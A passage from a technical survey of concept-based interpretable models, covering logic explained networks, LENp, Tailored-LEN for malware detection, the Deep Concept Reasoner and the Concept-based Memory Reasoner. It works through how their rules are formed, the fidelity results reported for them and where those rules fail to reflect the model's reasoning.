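Joining the rules for single examples can remove a copied sign, as it removed "soft" from the banana rule. This works only if the data contains examples with both values and the selection step keeps both conjunctions. If "soft" counts as relevant and every banana in the training data is firm, "not soft" stays in the class rule.

### Long strings of negations

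If most concepts are false in most examples, copied signs fill the rules with negations. The clearest published case is a task in which the concepts are the ten digits and the class is whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Exactly one concept is true for each image. The first conjunction that Barbiero and colleagues extracted for "odd" was:

one ∧ ¬zero ∧ ¬two ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬four ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬six ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬eight ∧ ¬nine

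The full rule has four more conjunctions like it, for three, five, seven and nine, making 50 literals in total, 45 of them negated. The rule is correct, and Barbiero and colleagues point out that none of the methods they compared it with recovered the right definition. But a person would write "one or three or five or seven or nine".

Standard simplification can't shorten the rule, because it removes a concept only if the table contains rows that differ in that concept alone, and no image is both a one and a three. If an engineer tells the simplifier that impossible combinations don't matter, it can reduce the rule either to the five positive literals or to "not zero and not two and not four and not six and not eight". Both versions fit the data equally well, since they agree on every image with exactly one digit.

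They disagree if no digit is recognised. One rule for "even" that Ciravegna and colleagues list from a μ network is ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine. If an image were so blurred that all ten concepts fell below 0.5, the rule would classify it as even.

The bird data, where most concept labels are 0, show the same pattern in milder form. For the black-footed albatross, the entropy-based network's rule has two positive literals and four negated ones, and the μ network's rule has three positive and seven negated. The μ network's rule includes "tail pattern not solid", while a ψ network's rule for the same species includes "tail pattern solid". Every albatross of this species has the same label for its tail pattern, so at least one of the signs contradicts the label. In a ψ network, a wrong sign could come from how the formulas are combined, because negating a hidden neuron's formula reverses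 the signs inside it.

Some designers reduce clutter by not printing negations. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, trained an entropy-based LEN to imitate a network that classifies graphs, such as molecules. They turned off the mechanism that selects concepts, so every conjunction included every concept, and then dropped the negated literals to make the rules easier to read. They state clearly that a missing concept is therefore negated. For molecules that may cause mutations, the printed rules were "P₀" for one class and "P₁ ∨ (P₀ ∧ P₁)" for the other, where P₀ and P₁ were the only concepts. Taken literally, these rules put a molecule with both concepts in both classes. Restoring the negations removes the overlap, because the first rule becomes P₀ ∧ ¬P₁ and the second simplifies to P₁. Someone who saw only the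 printed rules could easily think that P₁ was irrelevant to the first rule, even though its presence or absence decides the class.

### How well the rules match the networks

Ciravegna and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues tested their networks on the same four tasks. The first is to predict which intensive-care patients die, from 90 yes-or-no features. The second is to classify countries as electoral democracies or not, from indices of their political systems. The other two are the odd and even digits and the 200 bird species. The table gives each variant's fidelity on unseen data, followed by the average length of its rules in literals:

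| Variant | Intensive care | Democracy | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 51.6%, 20.6 | 69.7%, 5.4 | 65.7%, 96.9 | 77.3%, 16.0 |
| ReLU network | 75.6%, 39.5 | 96.4%, 18.4 | 99.9%, 73.3 | 89.3%, 60.6 |
| μ network | 88.4%, 15.8 | 94.7%, 9.1 | 99.8%, 80.5 | 95.2%, 14.7 |
| Entropy-based | 79.1%, 3.5 | 90.9%, 3.1 | 99.6%, 50.0 | 99.9%, 3.7 |

The ψ network has the most readable structure but the least reliable rules. Its rules for intensive care match its predictions only about half the time. The entropy-based network has by far the shortest rules on three of the four tasks, but its rule and its prediction differ for about one patient in five. These rules take the form "death if and only if ...", so a reader can't tell from the rule alone that it fails this often.

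The networks themselves are about as accurate as models without rules. On the bird data, the entropy-based network reached 93.0%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network working directly from the images and 81.6% for a decision tree. Koh and colleagues report lower figures for the same birds, with a different network and a different split of the data. On the intensive care data, the entropy-based network reached 79.1%, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary network and 77.5% for the tree. A decision tree predicts with its own rules, so its fidelity is 100% by definition, but its rules for intensive care had 67 literals on average.

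The rules worked well as classifiers on the bird data, where those from the entropy-based network had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 95.2%. On the intensive care data, the entropy-based network's rules scored only 66.9%, and those from the best LEN, the μ network, scored 71.8%.

Both papers also measured whether the same concepts appear in the rules when the network is retrained on a different part of the data. This consistency was 29% on intensive care and 36% on the birds for the entropy-based network, and 71% and 77% for the μ network. A concept's absence from one entropy-based rule is therefore weak evidence that it's irrelevant to the task. The measure counts concepts rather than literals, so it wouldn't detect a change of sign like the one for atrial fibrillation.

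High fidelity doesn't show that the signs are right either. Fidelity measures only whether the rule and the network give the same answer, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. The 45 negations in the digit rule don't lower fidelity.

### Filtering literals in text

Jain and colleagues proposed a fix, LENp, which tests each of the relevant literals for an example. It flips the concept, for instance by adding the word "C#" to the question, and runs the network again. If the predicted probability of the tag goes up, LENp discards the original literal. Otherwise, LENp keeps the literal. In the Stack Overflow example, adding "C#" makes the tag more likely, so LENp discards ¬C# and the explanation is just ".NET".

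The remaining signs still come from the input, as Jain and colleagues note, but a negation now has to pass a test of direction. A literal also passes if flipping it has no effect. The test flips only one word at a time, so if two missing words would have ruled out the tag only together, adding either one alone shows no effect.

LENp also builds the class rule differently. Earlier LENs added conjunctions one at a time, which can miss the best combination. LENp takes the k most frequent conjunctions, tries every subset and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. With k = 10 there are about a thousand subsets, and each additional conjunction doubles that number, so k has to stay small.

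To compare explanations, Jain and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict three tags and explained its decisions on 100 questions. They then changed the words that each explanation ranked as most relevant and measured how the prediction fell. On this measure, where lower is better, LENp scored 0.05. Two versions of LIME, a widely used method that scores individual features, scored 0.44 and 0.39, and the original LEN did slightly worse at 0.50. Some of LENp's lead is expected because it chooses its literals by a very similar test.

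A second experiment is more independent of the method. Jain and colleagues planted misleading words in the training data so that the model learned to rely on them, then checked whether the class rules revealed this. In the harder of two settings, LENp's rules exposed the planted words in 80% of 20 runs, compared with 10% for the original LEN and at most 5% for LIME. With a stronger bias, the figures were 95%, 55% and at most 25%. In a survey of 26 people, most with a background in computing, 85% found a planted word using LENp's class rules and 62% using LIME's scores. These results support using LENp's rules to find spurious evidence, but they come from a single dataset. They also don't test the negations, because the planted evidence was the presence of words.

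### Selecting rules for malware

Trying every subset of the conjunctions isn't feasible if there are thousands of them. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* when they used EMBER, a dataset of Windows program files with 400,000 harmless and 400,000 malicious labelled examples.

They also argue that the usual selection picks the wrong conjunctions because it ranks them by their individual accuracy. In a set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, a broad conjunction that matches 700 malicious and 200 harmless files classifies 75% of the files correctly. A narrow one that matches 200 malicious files and no harmless ones classifies only 60% correctly, because it misses the other 800 malicious files. The broad one therefore ranks higher, but five narrow conjunctions that each match a different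 200 malicious files would together match all 1,000 and no harmless ones.

Tailored-LEN therefore selects by precision, the share of a conjunction's matches that really are malicious:

1. Set the threshold to the precision of the network itself, keep the conjunctions that reach it, join them with "or" and measure the accuracy of the result.
2. Lower the threshold in small steps, for as long as the accuracy improves.
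3. Go back to the starting threshold and raise it in the same way.
4. Take the best set found, add its conjunctions one by one only if they improve validation accuracy, and simplify.

The search is fast because it tries a limited number of thresholds instead of all subsets. It stops in each direction at the first step that brings no improvement, so it can miss a better threshold further away.

Anthony and colleagues compared three kinds of class rule on 25,000 files, using 5 to 30 features. At every number of features they tested, Tailored-LEN's rules had higher accuracy and fidelity than those of the standard selection, with a similar or smaller number of terms. "Raw" rules, which join the most frequent conjunctions without further selection, predicted best but were far too long to read.

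These are small models for this task. With 10 features, a LEN trained on the full dataset classified 80.1% of files correctly and raised a false alarm on 24.5% of harmless files. Accuracy rose to 92.1% with 100 features and 92.3% with 1,000, then fell to 87.0% with all of them. The best conventional neural network in the comparison reached 95%. The gain in fidelity therefore applies to models with at most 30 features, and the experiment doesn't show how well the rules match the larger networks that come close to conventional ones in accuracy.

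The rules for individual files are short, and several depend on negations. One identifies malware by a section with high entropy (a sign of compressed or encrypted code) and no digital signature. Another combines a section that is both writable and executable with the absence of debugging information. A cybersecurity expert found all of these plausible, and noted that malware usually has no signature. The negations are also more reliable than those in photographs, because software can read the whole file and establish that it has no signature. But Tailored-LEN still copies the sign of each feature from the data. To find out whether the missing signature made the network more likely to classify a particular file as malware, an auditor would have to switch that feature on and run the network again, as LENp does with words.

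## Predicting sign and relevance for each example: the Deep Concept Reasoner

Barbiero and colleagues introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) in 2023. It trains neural networks to choose the sign and relevance of every concept, then calculates its prediction from the resulting rule. DCR can't make a prediction without this rule, unlike a LEN, whose predictions are the same whether or not anyone extracts a rule from it.

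DCR takes a truth degree and an embedding for each concept, usually both from a trained concept embedding model. Its neural networks use only the embeddings to build a rule for each example, and DCR then evaluates that rule using only the truth degrees. This design aims to keep the accuracy that embeddings provide without putting their uninterpretable dimensions into the rule. How the networks arrive at a particular rule is still as hard to explain as any other neural network's output.

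### Writing and evaluating a rule

Each class has two small networks, φ for the sign and ψ for the relevance. Both take the embedding of one concept and return a number between 0 and 1. A sign s near 1 makes the concept positive, and one near 0 negates it. A relevance r near 1 keeps the concept in the rule, and one near 0 drops it.

For the class "banana", the same two networks process "yellow", "round" and "soft", so they can tell these concepts apart only by their embeddings. They can therefore process a new concept without retraining, as long as its embedding has the right size.

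With c for the truth degree, DCR evaluates the rule in three steps:

1. **Literal:** ℓ = (s ⇔ c). The literal is true if the sign and the truth degree agree. With s = 1 it equals c, and with s = 0 it equals 1 − c.
2. **Relevance filter:** f = (r ⇒ ℓ), which means "not r, or ℓ". With r = 1 the filter passes the literal on unchanged. With r = 0 it returns 1 whatever the literal is, which makes the concept irrelevant.
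3. **Conjunction:** the class score is the minimum of f over all concepts.

Take a soft, yellow banana that isn't round, and suppose the networks return only 0s and 1s:

| Concept | Truth degree c | Sign s | Relevance r | Literal ℓ | After filter f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum of the last column is 1, so DCR accepts the banana with the rule yellow ∧ ¬round. The literal for "soft" is false because its sign is wrong for this fruit, but the filter removes it. If "soft" had a relevance of 1, the rule would be yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ ¬soft and would reject the banana.

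Anyone implementing this should follow the formulas, because some of the explanations contain errors. One sentence in Barbiero and colleagues' paper reverses the relevance values, giving "soft" a 1 and "yellow" a 0, which contradicts their own worked examples. Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, use the same formula but swap φ and ψ when they illustrate it.

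For graded values, with the minimum as "and" and the maximum as "or", the steps become:

- ℓ = min( max(1 − s, c), max(1 − c, s) )
- f = max(1 − r, ℓ)
- class score = the minimum of f over all concepts

The fruit from the first section, with yellow = 0.9, round = 0.2 and soft = 0.5, might then give these values:

| Concept | c | s | r | ℓ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
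| Round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For "round", the two maxima are 0.9 and 0.8, so the literal is 0.8. The filter compares that with 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and keeps 0.8. This is the lowest value in the last column, so it is also the score. Rounding the signs and relevances gives the same printed rule as before, yellow ∧ ¬round.

A concept that the printed rule omits can still change the graded score. If the relevance of "soft" were 0.4 instead of 0.16, its filtered value would be 0.6, and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. But as long as its relevance r is below 0.5, "soft" can't pull the score below 0.5, because 1 − r is then above 0.5.

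More generally, rounding the inputs before taking a minimum or a maximum, or before negating, gives the same yes or no as rounding the result afterwards. If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, a Booleanised rule therefore agrees with the graded rule on the example it was written for, unless some value is exactly 0.5. The two can still differ if the model picks the class with the highest score, because several classes may score above 0.5, or none. With the product instead of the minimum, they can disagree even when a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, as the ten literals at 0.9 showed.

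If "round" gets a 0 because the fruit's outline can't be seen, "not round" becomes fully true, as in any rule with graded negation. DCR could in principle avoid this, since an embedding may contain information about whether the outline is visible, and ψ could use it to drop "round" from the rule for that fruit. But training rewards this only if it improves the classification. The reader also couldn't tell from the rule whether "round" was missing because it was irrelevant or because the outline couldn't be seen.

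Gradient descent can train the whole system, either on embeddings from an already trained encoder or together with the encoder. PyTorch Explain's *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* trains everything together on XOR, minimising the concept error plus half the class error. These errors depend only on the predicted concepts and classes, so they don't constrain the rule beyond requiring it to give the right class.

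### How concepts compete for relevance

If ψ scored each concept separately, it could mark all of them as relevant. Barbiero and colleagues therefore make the concepts compete. Let mᵢ be the raw score that ψ's network gives concept i. The relevance is then:

- γᵢ = mᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(mⱼ)
- rᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ · average of all γ)

The first line is the logarithm of a softmax. In the second line, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and returns 0.5 for zero. A concept therefore enters the rule if its γ is higher than τ times the average γ.

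With τ = 1, the logarithms cancel and the formula reduces to σ(mᵢ − average m). A concept is then relevant if its raw score is above average, so about half of the concepts count as relevant if the scores are evenly spread. Since every γ is negative, a larger τ lowers the threshold and makes the rule longer.

The relevances in the graded example come from raw scores of 3 for "yellow", 2 for "round" and 0 for "soft", with τ = 1. Other values of τ give different rules from the same scores:

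| τ | Yellow | Round | Soft | Concepts in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 | yellow |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.16 | yellow, round |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | yellow, round, soft |

PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.functional* implements this formula and calls τ a temperature. The name makes it easy to confuse with the τ in the entropy-based LEN, which divides the scores. A higher τ brings more concepts into the rule in both models, but a value that works for one may not work for the other.

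The competition also makes a concept's relevance depend on which other concepts are in the list. Suppose an engineer adds "metallic", and the network gives it a raw score of −6 for bananas. The average score drops from 1.67 to −0.25, and with τ = 1 the relevance of "soft" rises from 0.16 to 0.56. "Soft" is now in the banana rule, even though "metallic" has nothing to do with bananas. So although new concepts can be added without retraining the networks, adding them may change the existing rules.

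If τ is larger than the number of concepts, every concept enters every rule. Every γ is negative, so none can be lower than their sum, which is the average times the number of concepts, and a larger τ puts the threshold below that sum. Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR with τ = 100 on XOR, Trigonometry and Mutagenicity, which have 2, 3 and 30 concepts. To study the effect of τ on rule length, they also trained it on the bird data with seven values from 0.1 to 10, all far below the number of concepts in that dataset.

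The choice of τ matters so much because the data do not determine the rule. Debot and Marra point out that if a fruit is yellow and not round, DCR can accept it with "yellow", with "not round" or with both. DCR accepts an example only if every relevant literal is true, so the signs in such a rule match the example's own concept values, just as copied signs do. Only the choice of concepts remains open. With 20 concepts, more than a million different rules would accept the same example.

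### From single rules to a class rule

DCR generates a new rule for each example, so there is no stored rule for "banana" to look up. To get an overview, Barbiero and colleagues round the rules for a class's training examples and join them with "or", as they do for a LEN. The PyTorch Explain software also merges identical rules and counts the examples that produced each one. For XOR, an entry might show that ¬c₀ ∧ ¬c₁ led to class 0 in 94 examples.

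The model never uses this class rule to make predictions, and Barbiero and colleagues call it an approximation. DCR evaluates each rule only on the example it was generated for. If the networks generate the rule "yellow" only when the embeddings already indicate a banana, the rule gives the right answer every time. As part of a class rule, however, it also classifies every lemon as a banana. The class rule can therefore be badly wrong even when every individual prediction is right, so an auditor has to measure its fidelity separately on new data.

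### XOR and Trigonometry

Barbiero and colleagues tested whether DCR recovers known rules on two artificial datasets of 3,000 examples each. They trained a concept embedding model, then trained DCR on its embeddings and truth degrees.

In XOR, each example is a random point in a square. The two concepts record whether each coordinate is above 0.5, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them is. DCR produced the four correct rules:

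- Class 0: ¬c₀ ∧ ¬c₁, and c₀ ∧ c₁
- Class 1: ¬c₀ ∧ c₁, and c₀ ∧ ¬c₁

The Booleanised rules disagreed with the graded ones in at most 0.02% of cases.

In Trigonometry, each example comes from three hidden numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The three concepts record which of them are positive. Barbiero and colleagues list two rules: the class is 1 if all three concepts are true, and 0 if all three are false. DCR reproduced both rules, with no disagreement between the Booleanised and graded versions.

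These results are weaker evidence than they look. The disagreement rates compare two versions of DCR's rule, which agree almost by construction when "and" is computed as the minimum. The match with the true rules is more informative, but τ = 100 puts every concept into every rule. The rule for an accepted example must then list all of that example's concept values, so DCR had to produce the four XOR rules if it classified the points correctly. With τ = 1 it couldn't have produced them, because two scores can't both be above their average.

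In Trigonometry, the class depends only on whether the first two hidden numbers add up to more than zero, so the third concept is irrelevant. A method that judged relevance well would leave it out, but both the "true" rules and DCR's rules include it. The two rules also cover only about a quarter of the examples. In about half of all examples, the first two numbers have opposite signs, and the concepts don't determine the class. For example, 3 and −1 add up to a positive number and 1 and −3 to a negative one, but the concept values are the same. If DCR gets such cases right, the information must come from the embeddings, through the networks' choice of rule. Barbiero and colleagues also use the rules to explain mistaken predictions, and in all four Trigonometry mistakes they list, the first two numbers have opposite signs.

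They also measured how much the explanations change under small random changes to the input that leave the prediction the same. DCR's explanations didn't change at all on XOR and Trigonometry, while those from LIME and the ReLU version of LEN did. This is again expected given τ = 100, because a rule that lists every concept value stays the same as long as those values do.

### Adding digits without digit labels

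MNIST-Addition is a harder test. It consists of 30,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with 20 concepts (ten possible digits for each of the two images) and 19 classes (the sums from 0 to 18). Each pair is labelled only with its sum, so DCR has to learn to recognise the digits and to work out which pairs give which sum.

Barbiero and colleagues compared DCR with four systems that start out with the rules of addition and need to learn only the digits:

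| System | Given the rules? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | yes | 97.2% |
| Embed2Sym | yes | 97.7% |
| DeepStochLog | yes | 97.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | yes | 98.0% |
| DCR | no | 97.4% |

DCR needed two extra components for this. Without concept labels, nothing pushes the ten values for an image, one per digit, towards a clear decision. The encoder could use the whole set of values as a code in which, for example, 0.6 for "three" and 0.4 for "eight" stands for a five. Barbiero and colleagues prevent this with a Gumbel-softmax layer, which draws one digit at random according to the predicted probabilities but still lets gradients through. For each image, the rule then receives values close to a single 1 and nine 0s.

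The other addition is a second predictor, a small network with 30 hidden neurons that predicts the sum from the concept values alone and has its own error term in training. It can succeed only if the concept values identify the digits. Without it, the encoder could store the digits' identity only in the embeddings, which φ and ψ read, and leave the concept values meaningless.

After training, someone still has to work out which concept stands for which digit, because the model learns its concepts and rules together and could swap "three" and "eight" in both without losing accuracy. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* describes how models can classify well with low-quality concepts, even if their designers fix the rules in advance.

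The list of rules is therefore better evidence than the 97.4%. Barbiero and colleagues pooled DCR's rules for 10,000 training examples and got 101 different ones. A hundred of them give the correct sums for the hundred possible pairs of digits. The remaining rule gives 8 as the sum of 3 and 6. It is easy to spot because it occurs only once, whereas each correct rule occurs between 72 and 137 times. Counting works so well here because all digit pairs are about equally common. In medical data, a correct rule for a rare condition might also occur only once.

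Each of these rules consists of two positive literals. For the sum 17, the class rule is "first digit 9 and second digit 8, or first digit 8 and second digit 9". The other eighteen concepts are at or near zero for such a pair, and DCR leaves them out as irrelevant, whereas in XOR it turned every zero into a negated literal. The experiment is good evidence that DCR can find the relevant concepts among many, but it doesn't test negation, because the rules contain no negated literals.

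Debot and colleagues treat the true rules for this task as having no irrelevant concepts, so each rule has two positive digits and eighteen negated ones. The short and long versions are equivalent as long as the model recognises exactly one digit in each image. If it recognises no digit in an image, neither version fires, because both need two positive digits. The versions differ if the model gives an unclear image a high value for both "three" and "eight". The short rules could then accept two different sums, while the long rules would accept none.

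Which version DCR produces depends on τ, which Barbiero and colleagues report for their other datasets but not for this one. Debot and Marra trained DCR on the same task with three values of τ, rounding the concept values before DCR used them. They then collected the rules it wrote for pairs that add up to 3:

| τ | Different rules for "the sum is 3" | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | the first digit is not 7 |
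| 1 | 25 | the second digit is 0, and the first is not 0, 2, 4, 6, 7 or 8 (plus eight negations for the second digit) |
| 10 | 4 | the first digit is 1, the second is 2, and all eighteen others are negated |

Only τ = 10 gave the four correct rules. If applied to all pairs, the rule for τ = 0.1 would give the sum 3 to nine tenths of them, and the rule for τ = 1 would also accept 5 + 0 and 9 + 0. Yet DCR's accuracy on the training data was nearly the same for all three values, at 96.3%, 95.4% and 96.9%. The networks generated these rules for pairs that do add up to 3, so the rules gave the right answer where DCR used them.

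This is a serious practical difficulty, because an engineer can't use accuracy to choose τ. Debot and Marra conclude that someone has to read the rules and must already know what a sensible rule for the task looks like. In their later study of models with sidechannels, they avoided the problem by replacing the competition with a plain sigmoid for each concept. This removes τ, but also the pressure towards short rules.

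Debot and colleagues also retrained DCR on MNIST-Addition with digit labels and rounded concept values. It reached 90.7%, lower than the original result despite the extra help from the labels. Their measure may be stricter, since it counts a pair as correct only if all 19 yes-or-no answers are right. Rounding also prevents the concept values from carrying extra information.

### Molecules without known rules

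The Mutagenicity dataset contains 4,337 molecules, and the task is to predict which of them cause mutations. It has no concept labels, and nobody has a list of true rules for it. Barbiero and colleagues trained a neural network on the molecular graphs and used a tool called GCExplainer to sort the atoms into 30 clusters according to how the network represents them. Each cluster serves as a concept, and people work out what it means by looking at five sample fragments. One cluster seems to stand for carbon atoms, and another for a complex arrangement of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen.

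Barbiero and colleagues could check the rules only indirectly, by looking for chemical groups known to be harmful. Many of the rules for mutagenic molecules include phenols and dimethylamines, which can be highly toxic in combination.

This is weak evidence at best. The rules have 13.6 literals on average, out of 30 concepts, so some of them would probably include a harmful group even if DCR chose concepts at random. Barbiero and colleagues don't report how often the same groups appear in rules for harmless molecules, for comparison. They also checked only whether a group appeared in a rule, not its sign, although a rule that gives "no phenol" as a reason for toxicity would count against DCR. The rules are also hard to read. A decision tree trained on the same concepts used only 4.8 literals per rule, though Barbiero and colleagues say that it performed worse.

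The figure of 13.6 is also hard to reconcile with the published method. With 30 concepts and τ = 100, the relevance formula keeps all 30 in every rule. The celebrity photographs show the same mismatch: the formula implies three literals, but the paper reports one. The reported counts may come from rules shortened before counting or from a different setting, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For anyone reimplementing DCR, checking the relevance scores directly is safer than relying on τ = 100 to give rules of similar length.

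### Limits

Barbiero and colleagues name three main limits of DCR. Its overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable, so class rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. Rules can become much more complex if two classes differ only in a large number of concepts, although they say this rarely happens in practice or in current benchmarks. DCR also needs concept embeddings, which require either a dataset with concept labels or a good method for discovering concepts.

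They also advise against using DCR for easy tasks, where logistic regression may be enough, and when the rules are known in advance, where a system such as DeepProbLog may be more stable. DCR has an advantage on tasks where embeddings hold information that truth degrees lack, such as Dot and the celebrity photographs, where it beat interpretable models by up to about 25%. Other groups have since reused its sign and relevance networks for text, in *CLMN* (2025), and tested DCR as a baseline, in *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025). In the latter, one pass through the large ImageNet dataset took DCR more than three days.

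For an audit, the most important of these limits is that DCR has no fixed rule for each class. Debot and colleagues stress that DCR generates its rules only when it receives an example, so nobody can inspect all of them before deployment, correct a bad one or prove that the model will never classify a round object as a banana. Pooling the rules for the training data doesn't solve this, because the networks may generate a new rule for the next example.

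## Storing roles in a fixed set of rules: the Concept-based Memory Reasoner

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns and stores a limited set of rules for each class, called the rulebook, whereas the Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each input. For each input, a neural network called the selector picks a rule from the rulebook, and CMR evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts. In the published experiments, each class had room for 3 to 20 rules.

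*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a thermostat that has 365 knobs, one for each day of the year, and a light that shows which knob works today. The owner has to understand only one knob at a time. In CMR, the knobs are rules and a neural network controls the light, but nobody can see why the network selects a particular rule.

### Three probabilities for every concept

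During training, a rule gives each concept three probabilities that add up to 1, for being positive (P), negated (N) or irrelevant (I). A small network computes them from a vector that CMR stores for the rule, and gradient descent adjusts both the network and the vector. For concept values cᵢ of 0 or 1, the probability that rule s is true is:

p(y = 1 | c, s) = ∏ᵢ ( Iᵢ + Pᵢ·cᵢ + Nᵢ·(1 − cᵢ) )

A concept that is present contributes I + P, and an absent one contributes I + N. The probability of irrelevance counts in the rule's favour either way. Suppose a rule for "banana" has these probabilities:

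| Concept | P | N | I | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Round | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

A yellow fruit that isn't round scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. A yellow, round fruit scores 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425.

Training maximises the following sum over all examples, where x is the input:

Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x) + log Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | c, s)

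The first part rewards correct concept predictions. The second rewards the selector and the rules together for giving the right class. Suppose the selector gives the banana rule a probability of 1 for a yellow, round fruit. The fruit contributes log(1 − 0.1425), or about −0.15, if its label is "not a banana", and log 0.1425, or about −1.95, if its label is "banana". Training can raise the −1.95 by changing the roles in the rule or by making the selector favor a different rule for this fruit.

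The roles of different concepts are independent within a rule, so the amount of computation needed for this calculation grows only with the number of concepts times the number of rules. Without this independence, training would require computing over every possible combination of roles.

After training, CMR keeps only the most likely role for each concept, which turns the example into the ordinary rule yellow ∧ ¬round. Debot and colleagues also round the concept values in their experiments to prevent leakage. However, the selector still outputs probabilities, and the final score is the average of all the rules for the class, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the selector gives 0.4 to yellow ∧ ¬round and 0.6 to a second rule that requires only "yellow". A yellow, round fruit scores 0.6 and CMR accepts it, although it doesn't satisfy the first rule. An audit log should therefore record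 the selector's probabilities as well as the top rule.

### Reading, editing and checking the rules

CMR replaces the Deep Concept Reasoner's sign and relevance scores with three probabilities. Its concepts don't compete for relevance, so it needs no temperature τ. Storing the roles matters more than this change because it lets an expert read the whole rulebook before deployment, edit it, and check what it guarantees.

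Experts can add their own rules or forbid a role in a learned rule. To stop "round" from being positive, an engineer sets its P to 0 and rescales N and I. Debot and colleagues describe this as setting the *logit* of P to 0, which doesn't work if taken literally. A logit is the raw score before the softmax, and a logit of 0 still gives a probability above 0, so the logit has to be a very large negative number instead.

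They suggest using such edits to remove biases. If a hiring model has a concept for the applicant's sex, an engineer could make it irrelevant in every rule. But the selector normally works from the input, not from the rules, so it could still choose different rules for men and women.

Formal checking works by treating the selector's choice as unknown. The example in the paper has two concepts and two rules. With fruit names, rule 1 is "yellow" (P, I) and rule 2 is "yellow and not round" (P, N). If s₁ and s₂ stand for the selection of each rule, c₁ for "yellow" and c₂ for "round", the model becomes a single logical formula:

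(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ ( y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) )

The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. A property passes the check if it holds in every case that the formula allows:

| Yellow | Round | Answer if rule 1 is selected | Answer if rule 2 is selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no |

"Every banana is yellow" passes. "No round fruit is a banana" fails because of the last row, even though one of the rules contains "not round". It would pass only if every rule for "banana" excluded round fruit. In practice, the selector might never choose rule 1 for a round fruit, but the rules alone don't guarantee this.

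A verified property holds for any input, but only in terms of the predicted concepts. If the model fails to recognise a round fruit as round, it can still call it a banana, because a stored "not round" is satisfied both when the fruit isn't round and when the model misses its round outline.

### How the selector can decide the answer alone

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can represent any yes-or-no classification that a neural network can, whatever the concepts are. Three rules are enough:

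| Roles | Rule for three fruit concepts | True when |
|---|---|---|
| All irrelevant | (empty) | always |
| All positive | yellow ∧ round ∧ soft | every concept is present |
| All negated | ¬yellow ∧ ¬round ∧ ¬soft | every concept is absent |

To answer "yes", the selector picks the empty rule. To answer "no", it picks a rule that is false for the fruit, which is the all-positive rule if at least one concept is absent and the all-negated rule if every concept is present. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any fruit, and the concepts have no influence on which one it gives.

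This explains how CMR can stay accurate when the concept list lacks information needed for the prediction. It also means that a prediction made with a readable rule may be correct for reasons unrelated to the rule. (The same argument applies to the Deep Concept Reasoner, which can generate all three rules.) Debot and colleagues say that the selector then becomes a proxy for the class, and that the model is only as interpretable as the rules it has learned.

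CMR learned all three rules in an experiment on photographs of celebrities. It had a single concept, "5 o'clock shadow", and had to predict whether a person had black hair, had wavy hair or was male. For each class, it learned the empty rule, the rule "5 o'clock shadow" and the rule "no 5 o'clock shadow". Debot and colleagues accept that these rules aren't meaningful, but consider them reasonable with only one concept.

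An empty rule also undermines formal checking. If the rulebook for "banana" contains one, the formula allows a banana with any combination of concept values, so no property of the form "never a banana if ..." can pass the check.

### Making rules resemble the examples

The remedy is an extra factor in the training objective, which rewards a rule for resembling the concept values of the positive examples that use it:

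∏ᵢ ( 0.5·Iᵢ + Pᵢ·cᵢ + Nᵢ·(1 − cᵢ) )

It is the evaluation formula with the probability of irrelevance halved, so the yellow fruit that isn't round gets 0.925 × 0.90 = 0.8325 instead of 0.9025. Debot and colleagues call the resulting rules prototypes, after the theory in cognitive science that people categorise things by their resemblance to typical examples.

For example, the model might use one rule for several bananas, and that rule gives the concept "soft" a role. For a soft banana, a positive role contributes a factor of 1, an irrelevant role 0.5 and a negated role 0. If all the bananas are soft, the positive role is best. If half are soft and half are firm, the positive and negated roles each give a factor of 0 for half of them, so the irrelevant role is best.

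When all the bananas are soft, the positive and irrelevant roles both make the rule true, so they would fit equally well without the extra factor. The factor favours including the literal. In effect, CMR copies the sign from a group of examples, much as a logic explained network copies it from a single example. "Not round" can enter the rule simply because the bananas that use the rule aren't round, even if no round fruit needs excluding.

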